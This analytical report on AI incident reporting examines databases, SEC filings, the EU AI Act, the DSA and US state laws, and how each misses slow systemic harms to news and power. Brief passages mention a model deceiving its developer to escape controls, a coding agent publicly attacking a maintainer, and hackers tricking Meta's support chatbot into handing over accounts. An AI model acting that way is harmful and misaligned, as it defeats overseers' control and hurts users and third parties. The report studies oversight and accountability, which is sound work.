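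The scheme covers technical faults, so it is of little use when a system worked as intended. YouTube's software may have recommended fraud videos to doubters simply because they were likely to watch them. But editors could also apply the labels "known" and "potential" to harm. For Incident 348, they could mark the difference in recommendations as known and any effect on viewers' beliefs as potential. Readers would then see that the evidence is good for the difference but weak for the effect.

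The AI Incident Database proposed recording repeated events as "incident variants", which have the same causes and AI system as a known incident and similar harms. Editors can attach a variant to an existing entry without researching and writing a new one. If hundreds of people report the same mistranslation, the database can show that it was common without listing hundreds of separate incidents.

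Variants are hard to apply to chatbots. Companies update their chatbots often, so editors have to decide whether a new version is still the same system. Variants also work poorly for harms like the one in Incident 348, because each variant is a separate event that somebody noticed, and such harms may have no individual cases to attach.

### Where slow harm drops out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to a database entry as a funnel with six steps. A case that fails at any step never enters the record. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. The table compares an expanded version of that example with a crash:

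| Step | Driverless taxi hits a pedestrian | Credit model penalises some postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can see the harm | Witnesses see it at once | Each applicant sees only her own refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises AI as a cause | The car has no driver | The refusal letter may not mention a model |
| Recording: someone makes a record that survives | Police write a report | The bank may replace the model and delete its data |
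| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | Reporters call the police | No victim can afford to sue, and no journalist investigates |
| Capture: a database picks up the report | Many English-language articles appear | Any article is in a local language |
| Scope: the case fits the database's definition | It is a single event | It is a pattern with no clear start |

Slow, widespread harm is most likely to go unrecorded because of the first two steps: nobody notices it, or nobody connects it with AI. A database can still reject a case at the last step if it accepts only sudden or separate events.

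An incident must pass all six steps to enter the database, so its chances at each step multiply. If a crash has an 80 percent chance of passing each step, its chance of being recorded is 0.8 to the power of six, or about 26 percent. If a slow harm has a 30 percent chance at each of the first two steps and an 80 percent chance at the other four, its chance of being recorded is under 4 percent. The database would then contain about seven times as many crashes as slow harms, even if both were equally common.

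The Turkish case was probably recorded because the victims were news sites. They measure their traffic every day, so they noticed the loss quickly. They knew that Google had changed its software, and they could publish the story themselves. A similar fall in visits to small charities or local clinics might never have reached a database.

Better editing of incident databases can't recover cases that nobody reports. For harms that are too widespread or private to report one by one, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the AI systems.

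### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. This standard is called financial materiality. Its supporters argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, so investors will hear about it. Under impact materiality, a company must also report the harm it does to others, even if the harm never costs it money. Double materiality combines the two standards.

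Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether AI harms reach investors. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and extracted the passages about AI. In the sections on risk, 2,367 of 7,495 passages described a harm that AI could cause or had caused. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then assigned the incidents and passages to MIT's 24 risk types and gave a supporting quotation for each label. Its agreement with a human coder (Cohen's kappa) was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages.

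Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC and another 329 lacked a suitable filing from before or after the event, which left 1,901. Allmendinger and colleagues called an incident "missed" if the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. "System failures" are cases in which a system broke down, gave false information or came under attack.

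| Type of harm | Matched incidents | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the information supply | 65 | 65 | 100% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 64 | 62 | 97% |
| Centralisation of power | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| All three social system harms | 169 | 165 | 98% |
| System failures | 796 | 263 | 33% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 950 | 50% |

In its January 2024 annual report, Alphabet warned that its AI could produce "harmful content". That warning covers one of the company's two incidents from November 2024, Gemini's message telling a student to die. Alphabet did not mention damage to the news supply in that report or the next one, so the other incident, the Turkish case, counts as missed.

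The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 66 percent of its system failures but for none of its social system harms. The figures were 60 percent and zero for Microsoft, and 61 and 4 percent for Meta. The gap has persisted over time. Since 2024, companies have failed to disclose the relevant type of risk in advance for 19 percent of system failures and 96 percent of social system harms.

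Even when a filing covers an incident's type of risk, investors usually learn little about the incident itself. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add details of the product or the harm to its warning, and companies themselves reported only 33. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of Instagram accounts. In its next quarterly report, Meta changed a warning that its AI work "may introduce" weaknesses to say that it had introduced them, but the new wording gave no details of the attack.

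### Why filings leave out social harms

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when someone can hold them accountable for it, something the public at large can rarely do. Consistent with this, companies disclosed the relevant risk for a large minority of discrimination and privacy incidents, whose victims can complain or sue, but for almost no social system harms.

Other results fit less well. Companies missed 42 percent of fraud and scam incidents, although fraud has obvious victims. In most of these cases, a third party misused the system, and US law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed any AI risk, even after incidents that injured workers or failed customers. This may be because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company.

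The timing of the disclosures suggests another explanation, which is that many companies added a standard list of AI risks after ChatGPT made the subject unavoidable, and the list did not include damage to the information supply. The share of companies that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022 to 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but only 6 percent of new disclosures came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Both explanations may be true, since a lawyer drafting such a list will probably start with the risks that lead to lawsuits.

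A company that doesn't disclose an incident hasn't necessarily broken the law, because it may have judged correctly that the risk would not matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not how much the incidents cost those companies, so they can't rule out that companies failed to disclose some expensive social system harms.

### How much depends on the categories

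The 98 percent figure is sensitive to how closely a filing has to match an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with looser rules:

| What counts as disclosure | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|
| The same risk type (24 types) | 33% | 98% |
| Any risk in the same domain (7 domains) | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 20% | 33% |

The middle row overstates how much companies disclose, because it would count a warning about inaccurate chatbots as disclosure of harm to the whole information supply. The strictest rule is also biased, because it can count a vague statement about faulty software as a warning about a system failure but does not count an equally vague statement about society. Under that rule, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about false answers from its Bing chatbot, but Alphabet's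 statement that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society" did not count towards any type of risk.

This bias may exaggerate the gap but doesn't create it. In any quarter since 2016, at most 2 percent of the companies named harm to the information supply, disinformation and surveillance, or centralised power in a filing as something AI could cause. The study is strong evidence that companies hardly ever name these harms in their filings, but weaker evidence of why.

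The results also cover only part of the industry, because private companies don't have to file. The study had to leave out OpenAI, which was involved in more incidents than any included company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X had the next most incidents among the excluded companies. Deliberate misuse makes up 43 percent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the matched ones, partly because nobody has identified the company behind many deepfakes. The incidents come from news-based databases, so the comparison also misses slow harms that never reached the news.

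European rules on sustainability reporting use double materiality, which means companies report their effects on people and the environment as well as the financial risks they face. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest comparing reports filed under these rules with the same incidents to see whether the missing harms appear there. They may not, because none of the ten topics in the European standards is specifically about AI.

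## How reporting rules could capture systemic harm

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing a harm and publishing it. A law can make a company disclose facts that no outsider could get, but only about events it defines as reportable. The main AI reporting laws define these events by deaths, injuries, physical damage and breaches of rights, which excludes most damage to shared knowledge and most shifts of power.

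### What companies must report

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to report "serious incidents". Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
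- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list closely follows the OECD's but leaves out harm to "communities", the OECD category that best fits the loss of a country's independent press.

The reporting duty in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* applies to providers of "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, lending and welfare. A provider must tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not software that ranks news. If the Turkish losses had happened in an EU country, Article 73 would not have required Google to report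 them.

Most harms to society from high-risk systems are reportable only under the third outcome, a breach of fundamental rights law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a hiring system that excludes an ethnic group. The two-day deadline also covers a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries. The Commission gives "the functioning of democratic institutions" as an example of such an interest, but adds that the event must also be a serious incident. Damage to democratic institutions can therefore shorten the deadline, but it can't by itself make an event reportable.

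Another difficulty is that the result of the draft's causation test can depend on whether a provider examines people individually or as a group. The test counts a failure as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. In the earlier example of the wrong polling date, a provider that examined each voter separately would find nothing to report, while one that examined the whole group would find about 50 lost votes.

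Article 73 has technically applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which the amendments of July 2026 left unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains those amendments, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their designs later change significantly. Few companies, if any, therefore seem to have a practical duty to report under Article 73 today.

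The Dutch benefits model shows what these rules could capture and what they could miss. Welfare decisions are on the high-risk list, and discrimination by nationality against thousands of applicants would probably qualify as a serious incident. But an agency that builds its own model counts as the provider, so the tax authority would have had to report itself. The government denied that nationality was even a risk factor. Public authorities also have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

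A separate duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. It took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its reporting deadlines, listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, run from two to 15 days, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" includes negative effects on "the society as a whole", so these developers must consider such effects when they assess their models, but the list of events to report does not include them.

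California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents" with the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
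- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted this definition and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

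| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Would damage to knowledge or a shift of power count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Only through a large-scale breach of fundamental rights law |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | Only through a breach of fundamental rights law |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
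| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours, according to the governor's office | No |

### Yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to naming these harms. Article 34 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search. They must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and on media freedom and pluralism. The companies must consider how their recommendation and ranking software contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

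A sudden loss of readers across a country's independent press would fall within Article 34 if it happened in the EU. But the law requires a yearly assessment rather than a notice about each event, so the public might wait more than a year to read about the loss.

Companies published their first assessments in late 2024. These generally describe each risk, list the company's policies and controls, and judge how much risk remains. A coalition of civil society groups analysed them in March 2025 and complained that the companies focused on harmful posts by users and paid too little attention to their own design choices. The coalition also found little data on whether the countermeasures worked. If a company rates the risk it poses to elections as low without giving a number to support the rating, outsiders can't tell a year later whether the risk has grown.

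The Commission can challenge a weak assessment. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly assessed and limited risks to elections, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential vote. Approved researchers can also request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. This access could be the most useful part of the law for a case like the Turkish one, because a researcher could ask how many visitors a search engine sent to each news site before and after an update.

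The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act link the two laws. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the Office. The amendments change who receives these reports but not which incidents must be reported.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules of this kind would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance to design eight criteria:

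1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does any exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Is it so dangerous that it needs immediate action, such as help with a biological weapon?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Can it spread across borders?
7. Did it do permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

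They then worked through ten incidents and asked at which step each would have raised an alarm, and on what evidence. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers spy with the help of Claude | Escalate | Immediate danger |
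| Grok users make sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Many small harms with a shared cause |
| The AI agent platform Moltbook exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Many small harms with a shared cause |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
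| An army uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| A user whom OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged commits a school shooting | Discard | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |
| Russia's GRU runs influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and lasting damage |
| The Pravda network targets chatbots | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and lasting damage |

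The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear role. They also caught both Russian campaigns, so rules can cover damage to shared knowledge if their designers plan for it. However, the evidence for one of the two is weak, because the case against the Pravda network cites NewsGuard's disputed test.

The Grok and psychological harm results depend heavily on judgement. Escalation requires level 4 of 5 on the severity scale, and neither case reached that level in any single category under the scale's definitions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless escalated both cases after considering the small harms together. Other assessors could reasonably have stopped at "alert".

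None of the ten incidents mainly involved a shift of power. The Turkish case would probably have reached "alert" at most. The outlets' losses probably shared a cause and Gazete Duvar's closure may be permanent, but the damage was mostly within one country, and the scale doesn't describe a severe loss of press freedom. Ten hand-picked incidents also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise among thousands of ordinary incidents.

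### Repairs for three weaknesses

Most current rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, and a developer may never see that harm. Gomez and colleagues would therefore require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. International health rules already work this way, since countries must report a single case of smallpox immediately. Gomez and colleagues found only one such requirement in the AI laws they examined, SB 53's clause on deceptive models. The EU code appears to contain another, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights.

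Few harms to knowledge or power would meet those three conditions. A reporting requirement that applies earlier and needs less proof might suit such harms better. For example, a rule could require companies to disclose any unauthorised change to a chatbot's instructions that alters its answers on political subjects. xAI could have reported the May 2025 change to Grok's instructions under such a rule without anyone having to prove that a reader believed the answers.

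Rules that assess each incident separately miss harms that add up. Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 sexualised Grok images an hour, or some 160,000 a day at that rate. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, and none would meet SB 53's thresholds on its own. Rules can address this by grouping incidents with the same cause. EU rules for financial firms already treat repeated small technical failures with the same cause as one major incident if together they pass the thresholds. Lawmakers responded to the Grok images more directly. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this.

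Some reporting thresholds are too vague to test, and others are too high. A developer can't easily search its records for "infringement of obligations under Union law". A breach that distresses 10,000 people may fall far below California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The financial rules use several moderate, measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, a duration of 24 hours, two affected countries and €100,000 in losses.

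A similar threshold for news might require a search company to report any update that cuts the traffic it sends to five or more of a country's news outlets by over 30 percent for two weeks. Google might have met that threshold during the first fall in October 2024, about three months before the second. It would not have had to decide whether its software had malfunctioned or press freedom had suffered. Companies could try to stay just below the threshold, so a regulator would also need the figures for smaller falls.

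### Tolerance levels for harms that never stop

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for an ongoing harm that affects a large population, is slight in most individual cases, and has no clear start or end. One of their examples is the gradual erosion of reliable information. Reporting rules designed for events can't handle such a harm, because they would require reports constantly if its existence were enough to trigger one, and would never require a report otherwise.

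Banks face the same problem with fraud. They know roughly how much they normally lose to it, and they investigate when losses exceed an agreed limit, called a tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Companies and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, then continuously measure the harm in each category, then set limits for sudden spikes and lasting increases.

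Suppose a company checks a random 100,000 chatbot conversations each week and normally finds 80 with severe reality distortion potential, close to the rate that Sharma and colleagues measured. The weekly count will typically vary by about 9 (the square root of 80) in either direction by chance. A limit set 27 above normal, three times that variation, would be 107. If the true level rose to 100 and stayed there, the weekly count would cross this limit in only about one week in four, but four-week totals would cross a limit set the same way, 374, about 90 percent of the time. A regulator therefore needs a weekly limit to catch spikes and a limit over a longer period to catch slow increases.

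Limits on change treat the present level as acceptable, which is a serious flaw. If a company recalculated "normal" every year, a harm could grow by 10 percent a year without setting off an alarm and be 2.6 times as common after ten years. A fixed ceiling would prevent this. The regulator should also track the total number of cases, which could rise as use grows.

Figures on ChatGPT users show why reporting rules need agreed categories first. OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent of weekly users covered possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the company counted signs of suicidal planning separately. Gomez and colleagues report the same 0.07 percent, about 500,000 people, as showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither of OpenAI's counts measures harm that ChatGPT caused, because people already in crisis also use chatbots. A rise in the share of these conversations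 that ChatGPT handles badly would be better evidence of harm.

Tolerances could also apply to power. Appeals Centre Europe already records how often companies fail to supply disputed content. A regulator could require an explanation from any company that fails to supply it in more than, say, 20 percent of eligible disputes.

### Who reports and who reads the reports

No single group sees every kind of harm. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET recommends three channels: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from citizens, including journalists and watchdogs. All three would use the same basic fields. In American healthcare, voluntary reporting alone missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. CSET also proposes an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents.

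The evidence on mandatory reporting is encouraging but comes from other fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries and cites a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent in states that closed this loophole.

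Voluntary reporting depends on trust. Since 1975, American aviation workers have filed more than two million reports with a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names from the reports. The railways copied the design, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and have few unions to encourage reporting, so they may behave more like the railways.

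Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices. The last column illustrates what might suit harms to knowledge and power, and is not their recommendation.

| Choice | Options | Possible design for these harms |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | A separate system for each |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Companies send totals, and anyone can send cases |
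| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Add social system harm |
| Stage of risk | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | All four, plus standing conditions |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory totals, voluntary cases |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open for companies, confidential for staff and small outlets |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulation | Publish totals and audit a sample |

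The first choice is the hardest because learning and accountability conflict. An engineer will describe a mistake more fully if nobody can fine her employer for it. But a company that benefits from a shift in power has no reason to volunteer the facts, so mandatory reports are probably necessary in such cases.

Under Article 73, reports go to authorities, and no one is required to publish them. So a news outlet that lost its readers would not learn that other outlets had suffered the same loss.

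In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for the content of reports. It has 29 criteria, including what happened, who suffered harm and how the system worked, but only some are compulsory. Shared fields would help researchers a good deal. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared data from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found only six fields in common: number, title, description, date, developer and deployer.

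Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies rarely contribute to it because a detailed account of a harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer wants to find. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where reporting is already familiar and less contentious, and broaden later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting.

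This advice is politically realistic, but it would put damage to shared knowledge and shifts in power last. Internal records would help a company fix a faulty ranking system, but the newspapers harmed by that system might never learn what went wrong. Governments could start with security and still require the largest platforms to report a few totals, since totals reveal less about any one lawsuit than a detailed account does.

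### A sample record for the Turkish case

The record below uses facts from the Turkish case. "Existing" fields appear in at least one of the two databases that Agarwal and Nene compared. "New" fields are illustrations.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Independent Turkish news sites lose readers after Google updates | Existing |
| Dates | First fall in October 2024, second from the end of January 2025, no confirmed end | Existing |
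| Developer and deployer | Google | Existing |
| Country | Turkey | Existing |
| Harmed parties | BirGün, T24, Gazete Duvar and other outlets, and their readers | Existing |
| Affected institution | The independent press | New |
| Direction of power shift | Away from the outlets and their readers. Google already controlled distribution. A gain for pro-government media is possible but unproven | New |
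| Baseline | Missing: the outlets published percentage losses but not full traffic figures from before October 2024 | New |
| Size of change | BirGün lost 60 percent of its traffic on average. T24 lost 33 percent of its users after the first update and 35 percent after the second | New |
| Confidence that outlets lost readers | High | New |
| Confidence that the updates caused it | Medium | New |
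| Confidence that Google targeted them | Low | New |
| Confidence that the public knew less as a result | Not assessed, because nobody measured it | New |
| Operator's reply | Google denies targeting particular sites or viewpoints | New |
| Linked incidents | Losses that publishers elsewhere attribute to Google's AI summaries | New |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if Google releases traffic data or a court rules | New |

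The separate confidence entries matter most, because they let someone accept that the outlets lost readers and still doubt the charge of censorship.

The missing baseline also shows a regulator or researcher exactly which figures to request. The review date prevents an early guess from becoming permanent. If comparable sites turned out to have lost as many readers without being demoted, the editor would lower the confidence that the updates caused the loss and keep the old entry visible.

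### Objections to recording systemic harm

Critics can reasonably say that "damage to shared knowledge" is too vague to put in a law. Vague rules help companies avoid their duties. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, faced with unclear rules on which safety documents to hand over, denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. But some entries in a report are vaguer than others. In the studies of incident databases, coders agreed well on the type of harm but poorly on its severity. A law could therefore require reports to state the type of harm and a measured quantity, such as lost visitors, and leave severity to later analysis.

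Governments could also abuse the category of systemic harm. Wei and Heim note that China's rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the state. A government that controls the press could easily call criticism an attack on public knowledge. Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring reports to cover only what a system did, such as how many visitors it sent to each outlet, and not whether the outlets' views were true. The body that keeps the record should have no power to remove content. These limits would protect people less in a country without independent courts, where publishers may be safer sending their evidence to a register abroad.

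The burden would depend mostly on how many measures a company had to track. With 50 measures like the weekly chatbot count, chance would cause about six false alarms a year, which a large company could easily investigate. A start-up would not have the resources to check 100,000 conversations a week, so the duty should depend on how many people a system reaches. Small companies can seriously harm a small group, and voluntary and citizen reports would have to cover those cases.

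Continuous monitoring also raises privacy concerns, especially when software searches conversations for signs of mental illness. A regulator needs only the totals, so companies can delete the sampled text after an auditor has checked some of the ratings. They can also withhold any count small enough to identify someone. Even so, people who know that software is rating their messages may stop asking for help.

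Whoever runs the register also gains power, because they decide which harms are officially recorded. A few enthusiasts already have some of this influence: Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's cases by May 2024. A government register could be worse, because regulators may avoid reports that make them look bad. The Dutch tax authority, for example, would have had a conflict of interest in deciding whether to record its own model. Regulators may also grow too close to the companies they oversee.

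Several registers with the same fields would be safer than one, because a case that one editor rejected could still appear elsewhere. American transport safety is a model for separating powers, since the board that investigates crashes can't write rules or impose fines. Each register should also publish the cases it rejects, with reasons, and let the people affected appeal. A newspaper could then challenge a rejection in public, which the Turkish outlets could not do when Google changed its rankings.
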